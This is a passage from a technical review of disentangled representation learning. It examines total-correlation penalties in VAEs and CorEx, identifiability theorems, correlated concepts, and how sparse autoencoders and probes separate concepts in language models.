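Yu and Welch then studied 41,965 real mouse cells of 64 types. They started with a type of connective-tissue cell from the heart, varied one latent factor at a time, and compared the generated cells with the real ones. Seven of the ten factors behaved like noise. The researchers interpreted the other three themselves. One ran from connective-tissue cells to the epithelial cells that line organs, which resembles a change that occurs in normal development and wound healing. Another covered the immune system, from blood stem cells to mature immune cells. The third ran from connective-tissue and blood-vessel cells to mammary and heart-muscle cells, a range with no obvious name.

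A larger and more recent comparison was less favourable to the penalty. In *GAHIB*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several autoencoders on 53 single-cell data sets and grouped the cells by their latent codes. They measured how well these groups matched a reference grouping using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match. An ordinary VAE averaged 0.647, β-VAE 0.513 and the model with a TC penalty 0.404. They think the penalties do harm because genes act in coordinated programmes, so forcing a model's factors to be independent breaks up the structure it should be learning.

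That explanation is plausible, but the experiment is not a good test of human concepts. The reference groups came from a clustering algorithm run on the same data after PCA, not from biologists, and only three of the data sets had cell-type or lineage labels curated by people. Plain PCA scored 0.735, higher than any autoencoder it was compared with, probably because the reference was based on PCA. Fu and colleagues also used each method's default settings and did not search for a better penalty strength. Their score measures whether whole codes form the right clusters, so a model could score poorly and still keep separate properties in separate factors.

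### Useful factors that have no name

All these comparisons reward factors that match something people have already described. But Ver Steeg points out that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of the processes that gene activity reflects. A group of genes that matches nothing in any database might be noise or might reflect a real process that nobody has studied. The databases also contain more about well-studied genes than about obscure ones, so the score favours factors that reflect what biologists already know.

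Pepke and Ver Steeg found a possible example in G159, one of their ovarian cancer factors. It seemed to be related to survival only over longer periods, and the relation was not statistically significant by itself. Its genes were linked to several things, including stem cells and the chemical control of DNA packaging, and no single label covered them. When they applied the factor to breast tumours without retraining it, they again found a difference in survival. They discovered only afterwards that its genes had important roles in a network that a laboratory study had connected with the spread of breast cancer. Nobody had previously linked that network to ovarian cancer.

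Researchers can test a factor before anyone has named it. They can check whether it appears again in another run, whether it predicts something in new patients, and whether it explains more dependence than factors trained on shuffled data. Pepke and Ver Steeg applied the last check to all 200 groups and found that the great majority seemed to contain real dependence. Similar checks could help show whether the seven mouse-cell factors that looked like noise really are noise, since varying a factor from a single starting cell may miss an effect that appears only in other cell types.

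However, a factor can pass these checks without being a human concept. Groups of neighbouring genes on a chromosome could pass them all, but a biologist interested in how genes work together would still discard them. A factor becomes a concept when people find it useful enough to name and learn to apply the name consistently. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five in a similar way, using factor analysis to group everyday words for personality and then naming the groups. If oncologists adopted a factor such as G159 in this way, a later match between the factor and their vocabulary would not be independent evidence that people and machines form the same concepts, because the oncologists would have learned the concept from the machine.

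## Why does independence not single out one set of factors?

The match between learned factors and human categories has varied with the data, the method and even the random seed. This is partly because many different sets of factors can be perfectly independent and fit the same data equally well, so a method cannot use independence alone to identify the set that people use.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

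Suppose some data come from two independent factors, A and B, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). A learner could instead store

U = (A + B)/√2 and V = (B − A)/√2

U and V are the A and B axes rotated by 45 degrees. They also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (Var B − Var A)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the total correlation (TC) of the new pair is also zero. The rotation loses no information, since A = (U − V)/√2 and B = (U + V)/√2. A decoder that first undoes the rotation will produce the same data.

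The correlation between U and A is 1/√2, so their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ½) = ½ bit. U and B, V and A, and V and B also share ½ bit each, so neither U nor V corresponds to A or B. The mutual information gap (MIG) would be zero, because U and V are equally informative about A and equally informative about B.

Rotating A and B by any other angle would also give independent variables, because the joint density of two independent standard normal variables depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change. If A were the height of a rectangle and B its width, U would be something like its overall size and V how much wider it is than tall. People could name either pair, and both fit the data equally well.

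Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain it by counting. When the factors are Gaussian, all the information in the data about how they were mixed is in the variances and covariances. Ten observed variables have 55 of these, but mixing ten factors into ten variables takes 100 weights, so the equations cannot determine the weights. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of data. This is a property of the model, so a better algorithm cannot make a model identifiable. Researchers usually relax the definition to ignore the order and scale of the factors.

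### From linear to nonlinear mixing

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) avoids the problem by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. If A and B are uniform, their values fill a square, which becomes a diamond when the axes are turned by 45 degrees. When one of the rotated factors, U, is near either extreme, the other, V, must be near the middle of its range, so the two are dependent. Their TC is about 0.44 bits, compared with zero for A and B, so independence does select the original axes in this case. Linear ICA can recover the factors, apart from their order, scale and sign, as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

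A neural network can transform the factors nonlinearly as well as rotate them, and then assuming the factors are non-Gaussian no longer helps to identify them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA always has solutions with independent components, but that these solutions are far from unique. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trace the method for constructing such solutions to work by Darmois in the 1950s.

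Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. Let the first factor be a person's height percentile, and the second their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. Knowing the first doesn't help predict the second, so the two factors are independent, whatever actually causes height and weight. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair. The same method works for any number of continuous variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as one of the independent components. In a photograph, for example, the brightness of the top left pixel could be one.

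### The impossibility theorem

The theorem by Locatello and colleagues applies this reasoning to disentanglement. Let z be a set of two or more independent latent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f with two properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, so its components are also independent.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one of the old factors changes all of the new ones.

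The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which makes every factor uniform.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian factors with a matrix that has no zero entries. They remain independent standard normals, as in the example above.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distribution.

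Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the object is at (0.9, 0.5). Converting each coordinate to a standard normal value gives (1.28, 0). A 45-degree rotation turns this into (0.91, −0.91), and converting back gives new factors of (0.82, 0.18). If the object moves sideways to (0.5, 0.5), the new factors become (0.5, 0.5), so both change even though only the horizontal position did. The new factors are still independent because rotating independent standard normal variables keeps them independent, whereas rotating the uniform positions directly would have made them dependent. Infinitely many rotations mix the positions like this, and each gives a different function from positions to factors.

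Suppose a method finds a code that perfectly matches the factors z. A second model could use f(z) as its factors, with a decoder that first undoes f, and it would produce the same images with the same probabilities. The same code would mix up the second model's factors. Because the method uses only images, it can't determine which of the two models generated them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data would not help, since even infinitely many images reveal only their distribution.

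The theorem covers every prior with independent, continuous factors, not only Gaussian ones. Its main novelty compared with the 1999 result is that the alternative factors are completely entangled with the original ones. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) later argued that a model is unidentifiable under any prior that does not depend on another observed variable.

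Most variational autoencoders (VAEs) have a standard normal prior. Rotating the factors leaves this prior unchanged, so independence cannot single out one set of them. For this reason, Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest treating a VAE as a nonlinear version of principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data along perpendicular directions of greatest variance. On this view, the code as a whole can describe the data well, but the individual factors need not mean anything.

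The theorem rules out an unsupervised disentanglement method that works for every possible data set, and it allows decoders of any complexity. It does not show that unsupervised disentanglement must fail in practice, because real images come from a narrower range of processes, and a network may find some decoders much more easily than others. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that success requires both an inductive bias in the method, so that it favors some solutions, and structure in the data, so that the favored solutions are the right ones.

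### The accidental bias of VAEs

One source of bias is that VAE encoders usually add noise to each latent factor separately, so the covariance matrix of the noise is diagonal. Designers adopted this mainly because it is easy to compute. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, showed that it also makes some axes better than others for the training objective. If the noise could have any covariance, rotating the code would not change the objective.

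The noise passes through the decoder and damages the reconstruction. The KL penalty makes it expensive to remove the noise, but the encoder can put more of it on the factors that affect the image least. In the researchers' example, a decoder turns two factors, x and y, into three pixel values: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise variances are s and t, the average squared error is

(4² + 3² + 5²)s + (1² + 1² + 1²)t = 50s + 3t

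Suppose the penalty keeps the product of the two noise variances at 1. The minimum error is then 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5, with most of the noise on y. After a 45-degree rotation, the two factors affect the error almost equally, and the error becomes 30.5s + 22.5t. Its minimum is 52.4, so the VAE objective favors the original axes, although both codes contain the same information.

However, turning the original axes by about 5 degrees lowers the error to 23.2, because the two factors then change the pixels in exactly perpendicular directions. A VAE would therefore learn axes slightly different from x and y, even if x and y were the true factors. Rolínek and colleagues proved that the perpendicular arrangement is optimal in a simplified version of the training problem. This version also covers nonlinear decoders by treating them as linear around each data point.

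They also tested the explanation by giving β-VAE an encoder whose noise could have any covariance. On dSprites, its score on a modified version of MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, barely above the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The objective still included the KL penalty, with the part that penalises TC, but nearly all of the penalty's benefit had disappeared.

The mechanism can't separate two factors that affect the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, because every rotation of them is equally good. Horizontal and vertical position nearly meet these conditions for a round object on a plain background. This may be why one participant tested by Ross and colleagues found that two of an ordinary VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally.

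### Using information beyond the images

Another approach is to give the model additional information, such as when each data point was recorded. Suppose A and B are Gaussian signals recorded over time. In the first minute, both have a variance of 1, so U and V are independent. In the second minute, A has a variance of 4 and B has a variance of 0.25. A and B are still independent, but U and V now have a correlation of −0.88 and a TC of about 1.1 bits. A learner that requires independence within each minute can therefore reject the rotated pair, U and V.

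Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into iVAE, a model whose prior depends on an auxiliary variable such as a time segment or a class label. The factors must be independent once that variable is known, and their distributions must change enough from one value to another. For five factors whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires at least eleven suitably different segments. The model is then identifiable up to the order of the factors and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, the rotation problem remains.

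In a test with five artificial signals and forty segments, the factors iVAE found had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to recover the signals. The comparison favoured iVAE because the data had the structure it assumes and the other models did not use the segment labels. Still, the TC penalty did not make up for the missing information. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part of the claim.

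### Restricting the decoder

The impossibility theorem relies on a decoder that can undo any function f, so a third approach is to restrict the decoder. In 2022, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved that independent factors are identifiable if the decoder is a conformal map. Such a map preserves angles, so it stretches space equally in every direction at each point. This is a severe restriction because every factor must affect the image equally strongly. The paper proved only partial results for the broader class of decoders in which factors have perpendicular effects of different strengths.

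Simon and colleagues proved identifiability for a version of that broader class. They call the requirement of perpendicular effects functional orthogonality. If f is now the decoder, the condition is

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every pair of different factors

The theorem also needs the decoder to be invertible and very smooth, and it excludes interactions that appear only when several factors vary together. Even so, these conditions do not settle the matter. A ball's position on a field can be given as x and y, or as a distance and an angle from some point, and in both systems the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions. Simon and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions:

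- The factors are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- Each factor has a limited range, and every combination of values within those ranges is possible. The factors may be correlated.

Under either assumption, any two models that satisfy the conditions and produce the same data have the same factors, apart from their order and how each one is scaled. On a rectangular field, the second assumption favours x and y, because a very large distance is possible only towards the corners. On a round field, x and y would violate that assumption, because a ball at the far right edge can only be halfway up.

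This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because most of the functions used in its proof would break the orthogonality condition. The ban on several Gaussian factors is also essential, because if two Gaussian factors affect the data equally strongly, rotating them keeps their effects perpendicular, and more than one set of factors fits the data again. A standard VAE's prior makes all the factors Gaussian and unbounded, so strictly speaking neither version of the theorem covers it.

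The researchers tested the theorem with 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that map data to latent factors. The artificial data had three, six or nine factors. Half of the flows received an extra penalty when the factors' effects on the data were not perpendicular. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to find the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. The penalised flows did about as well when the true factors were dependent. Because the data were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the experiment confirms that training can find the solution, but not that ordinary images have this structure. Enforcing perpendicular effects efficiently on high-dimensional data remains an open problem.

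Many human concepts seem unlikely to meet the condition. For example, a lamp and a window may both brighten the same wall, so their effects on the pixels point in similar directions. People still easily think of the two lights separately.

### How much credit does the penalty deserve?

Simon and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that penalising TC is what makes VAEs disentangle factors. First, the training objective of an ordinary normalising flow can also be split into parts that include the TC of its latent factors, yet such flows don't generally disentangle anything. The second reason is an experiment, similar to one by Rolínek and colleagues, in which Simon's team replaced β-VAE's diagonal encoder with a more flexible one and called the resulting model β-FlowVAE. The table shows average scores over ten runs.

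| | β-FlowVAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, MIG | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3D Shapes, MIG | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 3D Shapes, DCI disentanglement | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On 3D Shapes, the diagonal encoder made a bigger difference than the extra weight on TC, while on dSprites the two contributed about equally. With only ten runs per method, the penalty's benefit on dSprites is probably real, but its benefit to MIG on 3D Shapes is small compared with the variation between runs. The flexible encoder may also have been harder to train, which would exaggerate the diagonal encoder's importance. Both experiments started from β-VAE, so they don't show what would happen to β-TCVAE or FactorVAE without a diagonal encoder.

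A total-correlation (TC) penalty can reject a code whose factors depend on each other, which narrows the choice. On a rectangular field where every position is equally likely, for instance, distance and angle are dependent while x and y are not, so the penalty favours x and y. But infinitely many codes have zero TC, and the penalty cannot distinguish between them. When a model learns axes that people recognise, something else must have contributed, such as the encoder's noise, the shape of the decoder or the way the data set's makers chose its factors. Independence may still be useful in combination with these, as it is in the first version of Simon and colleagues' theorem.

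Rolínek and colleagues found a bias that favours perpendicular effects but does not directly favour independent factors, so they think it makes sense for methods such as β-TCVAE to add a term for independence.

### Does CorEx escape the problem?

The original version of correlation explanation (CorEx) uses discrete factors. These have no probability density, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them as stated. Discrete factors also allow fewer alternative sets of factors. Two bits, for example, have only four combinations of values and can't be rotated by an arbitrary angle.

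Some ambiguity remains when A and B are both fair, because a learner can still replace B with the earlier "differ" bit. But A and the "differ" bit are independent only because B is fair. If B is 1 in 40% of cases, the "differ" bit is 1 in 60% of cases when A is 1 and 40% when A is 0, so it depends on A. If A is biased too, A and B are the only two independent bits that together identify all four outcomes, apart from swapping the labels 0 and 1.

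Separate groups of observed variables help single out A and B even when both are fair bits. Suppose three observed variables copy A and three others copy B. With A and B as its factors, CorEx explains (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4 bits of total correlation. With the "differ" bit in place of B, it explains only 2, because that bit carries no information about any single observed variable. A and B therefore score higher under CorEx's objective, even though the other pair is equally independent. Linear CorEx has continuous factors, so it can't rely on discreteness, but its bias toward giving each variable a single parent similarly disfavors rotated factors.

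So CorEx avoids this form of the problem because its objective explicitly includes a strong inductive bias. But these examples don't prove that its solution is always unique. Suppose an object is equally often red, green or blue, and several variables record its colour. A single two-valued factor could separate any one colour from the other two, and by symmetry all three choices would score the same. Random starting values would then determine which one CorEx found.

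The bias also has to suit the data. It suits a personality survey better than an image. Changing an object's position, size or shape can alter the same pixel, so no division of the pixels into separate groups would match those concepts.

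## What happens when the concepts are themselves correlated?

β-TCVAE and FactorVAE penalise dependence between latent factors, but many concepts that people keep apart are dependent. Women tend to have longer hair than men, yet people treat hair length and gender as separate concepts and can easily picture a man with long hair. A code with one factor for each concept would have to incur the penalty.

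### The least total correlation a correct code can have

Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are women, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair. Each trait has an entropy of 1 bit. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so their joint entropy is about 1.72 bits. The traits therefore share about 2 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits of information.

If one latent factor identifies gender without error and another does the same for hair length, the two factors must share at least 0.28 bits, because processing two variables separately cannot increase the information they share. Adding more factors cannot reduce the total correlation (TC), so any code containing these two has a TC of at least 0.28 bits. β-TCVAE with β = 6 then penalizes the code by at least 1.7 bits per image, and FactorVAE with γ = 40 adds about 11 bits to the ordinary VAE objective.

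Another code avoids the penalty without losing information. It keeps the gender factor but replaces hair length with a bit that records whether a person's hair is typical for their gender. This bit is 1 for 80% of women and 80% of men, so it is independent of gender and the TC is zero. The two bits together still determine hair length, but the "typical" bit alone carries no information about it, since half the people with typical hair have long hair. A code could instead keep hair length and replace gender with the "typical" bit. The penalty therefore allows either concept to have its own factor but discourages separate factors for both.

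In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues proved more generally that if the true factors are dependent but the model's prior treats its latent factors as independent, then under some smoothness conditions the model can match the data distribution only if its code is entangled. The correct code therefore fits worse than an entangled one, because a model that used it would generate long-haired men too often. This goes further than the impossibility theorem, which shows that when the factors are independent, infinitely many other codes fit as well as the correct one.

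A model can also avoid the penalty by discarding information. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, study supervised methods that learn a separate representation for each labelled attribute. They build on earlier work showing that forcing the representations of correlated attributes to be independent loses information about those attributes. One remedy is to require independence only among examples with the same label. The correct code for hair and gender meets this requirement, because the gender factor does not vary among women or among men. But the remedy needs labels, and hidden correlations can remain within a label. In Hu and Chen's example, two people share the label "walking", but one mostly strolls and the other walks briskly.

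Correlated concepts are less of a problem for correlation explanation (CorEx), which recovered the Big Five personality traits even though they are correlated. Partial disentanglement allows factors within a group to depend on each other, but it does not separate the concepts within that group.

### Mild correlation in face poses

Chen and colleagues tested β-TCVAE on dependent factors using computer-generated faces. They varied only the pose, which has a horizontal and a vertical angle, and sampled the poses in four ways:

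- Scheme A sampled the two angles uniformly and independently.
- Scheme B made some angles more common than others but kept the two independent.
- Scheme C made the angles dependent but uncorrelated, so there was no overall linear trend between them.
- Scheme D made them both dependent and correlated.

β-TCVAE did better than β-VAE and InfoGAN under every scheme, usually with a much higher median mutual information gap (MIG). Good solutions were possible under all four, but biased sampling generally made them rarer. So the penalty did not prevent the model from finding dependent factors, and β-TCVAE remained the best of the three methods.

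The dependence was mild, however. Every pose could occur, and the most common was only four times as likely as the rarest. That limits the information two factors can share to about 0.34 bits, not much more than hair length and gender share in the example above. The experiment also had only two factors to separate.

### When the factors merge

Träuble and colleagues examined stronger correlations in a much larger experiment with 4,260 models. For the unsupervised part, they trained the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, including β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, on versions of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. In each version they correlated one pair of factors and sampled the rest uniformly. The pair followed

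p(c₁,c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ² )

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A smaller σ keeps the pair closer to a straight line, so the correlation is stronger. If the factors were continuous, the settings σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 would give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. The correlation between hair length and gender in the example is 0.6.

At σ = 0.2 and 0.4, the models trained on 3D Shapes typically used two latent factors that each mixed object size with viewing angle. One changed both properties together, following the main trend in the data, and the other captured departures from that trend. Even the most disentangled of the 180 models trained at σ = 0.2 mixed the two properties this way. At σ = 0.7, the mixing was no longer visible.

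The table shows how hard it was to separate the correlated pair using the latent factors, averaged over the models. Higher scores mean more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

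The effect is large only on 3D Shapes. On the other two data sets, the models separated the pair poorly even without correlation, so there was less separation for correlation to reduce. Träuble and colleagues also found that standard disentanglement scores could fail to reveal the problem because they average over all the factors.

A few labels greatly reduced the entanglement. The researchers took a trained model, found the two latent factors that best predicted the correlated properties, and replaced them with linear-regression estimates of those properties. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels barely improved the scores further. The mixed factors had therefore kept the information about both properties, and the labels were mainly needed to find the right axes. Linear regression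 sometimes failed, for instance when a property such as colour had no natural order.

### Concepts that can change separately

Some researchers reply that independence was the wrong definition of separateness. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define factors as separate if changing one does not change another, even when a common cause makes them correlated. In their hypothetical example, 3D printers can print certain shapes only in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated among the printed objects even though neither causes the other.

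The difference lies between observing a value and setting it. In the hair example, 80% of the people with short hair are men. If a barber cut everyone's hair short, half of the people with short hair would be women, because a haircut doesn't change anyone's gender. In Suter and colleagues' notation, setting factor j leaves the distribution of factor i unchanged:

p(gᵢ | do(gⱼ)) = p(gᵢ)

Their definition requires that neither concept influence the other. Hair length and gender may not fully qualify, since expectations about gender influence how people wear their hair. Foot length and height, Träuble and colleagues' example, fit better because age and sex affect both.

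This definition matches how people use concepts better than independence does, but it is harder to turn into a training objective. Unlabelled photographs show which properties occur together, but not what changing one of them would do. Träuble and colleagues added some of this missing information by training a version of β-VAE on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without labelling which one. The models often scored perfectly on DCI disentanglement, however strong the correlation. The pairs followed the same correlation, so the models did not need examples of unusual combinations. Neighbouring video frames might provide similar pairs in practice.

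Another approach needs no pairs and requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. Simon and colleagues used a similar condition in one version of their theorem. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) shows that a common cause can correlate two causally separate factors without making any combination impossible, provided it never rules out any values. In the hair example, the correct code meets the condition because long-haired men exist. The code with the "typical" bit meets it too, so the condition removes the reason to prefer the wrong code but does not rule it out.

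Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues turned this idea into a penalty in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022). For each pair of latent factors, they take all the values in a batch and form every possible combination. They find the combination furthest from its nearest real code in the batch and penalise that distance. This penalises gaps in the possible combinations, but not necessarily an uneven distribution across them.

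The table gives median DCI disentanglement, out of 100, for models trained on correlated versions of 3D Shapes and tested on uncorrelated images. The correlated pairs used σ = 0.1. In the last column, one factor was correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

| Method | No correlation | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | One with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
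| FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-VAE with the new penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE with the new penalty | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

β-TCVAE lost more than a third of its score with three correlated pairs, though it still beat β-VAE in most columns. Adding the new penalty helped both methods at every level of correlation, but did not prevent the decline. On MPI3D, the best settings gave the KL and TC terms no weight at all, leaving only reconstruction and the new penalty. This is fairly direct evidence that pushing factors towards independence was not useful there, even without correlation.

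The newer image method in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* relies on the same assumption. It combines latent factors from two images and trains the model to make the result look realistic. Some human concepts violate this assumption. For example, every spaniel is a dog, and the imaginary printers cannot produce every shape in every colour.

### Correlated concepts in language models

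Language models learn from text full of correlated concepts, and researchers look for those concepts in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It encodes the activations a as a list of latent factors, usually longer than the original list of numbers, and decodes these into a reconstruction â. For any input, most of the latent factors are zero. The usual training loss is

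‖a − â‖² + λS

where S penalises codes with too much activity and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Some versions simply keep the k largest values instead. Neither probes nor SAEs optimise TC. An SAE incurs a cost for using a latent factor, but no extra cost because that factor tends to be active alongside another. Tests of these tools can therefore show whether correlated concepts are separable, but not whether a TC penalty would separate them.

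An SAE with too few latent factors can still mix correlated concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on artificial activations with two known features, one of which was twice as likely to be active when the other was. An SAE with one latent factor could mix the two features, because a mixture reduced the reconstruction error. An SAE with two latent factors learned them correctly despite the correlation. Chanin and colleagues think SAEs for real language models are almost certainly too narrow to give every feature its own factor. They found signs of mixing at every width they tested, up to 65,536 factors, although wider SAEs had much less.

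Hierarchical concepts cause a different problem, which gets worse as SAEs get wider. A factor for American cities may not activate on New York because a more specific factor activates instead, and having fewer active factors lowers the sparsity penalty. So the penalty can also distort a human concept, even though it doesn't require factors to be independent.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), an SAE recovered artificial features equally poorly whether or not they were correlated, explaining 36% of their variation on average. Correlation mattered more when the researchers pieced together curved features from the SAE's latent factors after training. It lowered the variation explained from 60% to 41% with one procedure and from 65% to 59% with another. A method that gives each feature a block of several latent factors from the start explained 77% with or without correlation.

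In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They raised the correlation between two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating some sentences more often. They then measured how strongly each tool's best single output correlated with each concept.

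Probes did best until the correlation reached 0.9. Probes and one type of SAE, SpADE, held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Another type, the SSAE, held steady up to 1.0. It learns from differences in activations between paired sentences in which some concepts change. These pairs resemble the image pairs that helped Träuble and colleagues. In both cases, information about change within pairs made up for the correlation.

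Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the SAEs' latent factors could change concepts separately. Most factors responded to only one concept, though each concept was spread over many factors. But when they raised the factor that best matched one concept, the model's representation of other concepts often changed too. On Pythia-70M, with the simplest SAE, the effect on the intended concept averaged only about 0.3 times the total effect on unrelated ones. This ratio was almost the same whether the correlation in the training sentences was 0.1 or 0.9, so the correlation probably did not cause the side effects.

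The language models were already trained and stayed fixed during the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that the tools can find concepts in correlated data when the model already represents them distinctly, but not how correlation affects a model still learning its concepts. The sentences were also artificial and covered only four concepts.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, studied a correlation that occurs naturally. They used short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions, and the activations of BERT, an older language model. With the help of labels, they looked for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the activations, that held each concept. They then asked four questions:

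- Retention: how well can a classifier predict the concept from its subspace?
- Leakage: how well can it predict the concept from what remains outside?
- Purity: how poorly can it predict the other concept from the subspace?
- Interference: how poorly can it predict the other concept after the subspace is gone?

Two methods each found a subspace of BERT's representations that predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing the subspace found by logistic regression still let a classifier predict gender with 98.7% accuracy. Removing the one found by LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, lowered accuracy to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so a subspace can predict a concept well without being the only place the model represents it.

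Removing gender with LEACE lowered accuracy for profession only slightly, from 74.7% to 73.5%. Removing profession lowered accuracy for gender more, from 99.1% to 84.9%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute much of this asymmetry to the size of the gender subspace, which has only one dimension and is therefore unlikely to overlap with much else.

The correlation also limits how separate the two subspaces can be. The profession subspace found by LEACE predicted gender with 73.4% accuracy, but even a subspace that encoded only profession would carry some information about gender, just as hair length predicts gender with 80% accuracy in the earlier example. And if what remains after erasing profession must not predict profession at all, the erasure must also remove some information about gender, because gender helps predict profession.

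## Do separately trained models find the same factors?

If a data set has one natural set of factors, models trained on it separately should find that set even when they start from different random weights. Researchers can test this without labels, but the result depends on what they compare. They can check whether two models hold the same information, place the same items close together, or have individual factors that correspond one to one.

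Two models can have the same information, and even the same distances between items, without having the same factors. Rotating two Gaussian factors by 45 degrees preserves every distance but changes both axes. Of the earlier learners, one stored A and B, and the other stored A and a bit for whether A and B differ. They have the same information but different distances, because changing only A changes one bit in the first learner and both bits in the second.

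### Choosing models by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, used agreement between separately trained models to select well-disentangled VAEs. Their premise was that disentangled models are all alike, while each entangled model is entangled in its own way. The claim that disentangled models are alike relies on Rolínek and colleagues' finding that the VAE objective favours axes with perpendicular effects on the image. Models that reach those axes should differ only in the order and sign of their factors. The claim that entangled models differ has less theory behind it and rests mostly on experiments in which networks trained on the same task ended up with different internal variables.

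Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), works as follows:

1. Train several models with the same settings but different seeds.
2. Run the same images through two of the models and record the value of every latent factor.
3. Measure the similarity between each factor in one model and each factor in the other, ignoring the sign. The similarity is either a rank correlation or a weight in a regression that predicts one model's factor from all of the other's.
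4. For each factor that carries information about the images, square its largest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities. Average the results over both models' informative factors.
5. Give each model the median score from its comparisons with the others.

Suppose two models each have two factors for position. If each factor matches exactly one in the other model, the UDR score is 1. If one model's axes are rotated 45 degrees from the other's, every similarity between their factors is about 0.71, and the score is 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), or about 0.35. Canonical correlation analysis, a common way to compare networks, allows any linear recombination of the factors, so it would treat the two models as identical. Duan and colleagues rejected it for that reason, and UDR instead measures agreement on individual factors.

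They applied UDR to 5,400 VAEs of six types, reusing models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. The average rank correlation between UDR and four label-based scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when they also compared models with different penalty strengths. The label-based scores correlated with each other only slightly better, at 0.67 on average. For β-TCVAE, UDR's correlation with the mutual information gap (MIG) was 0.81 on one set of images but 0.40 on another.

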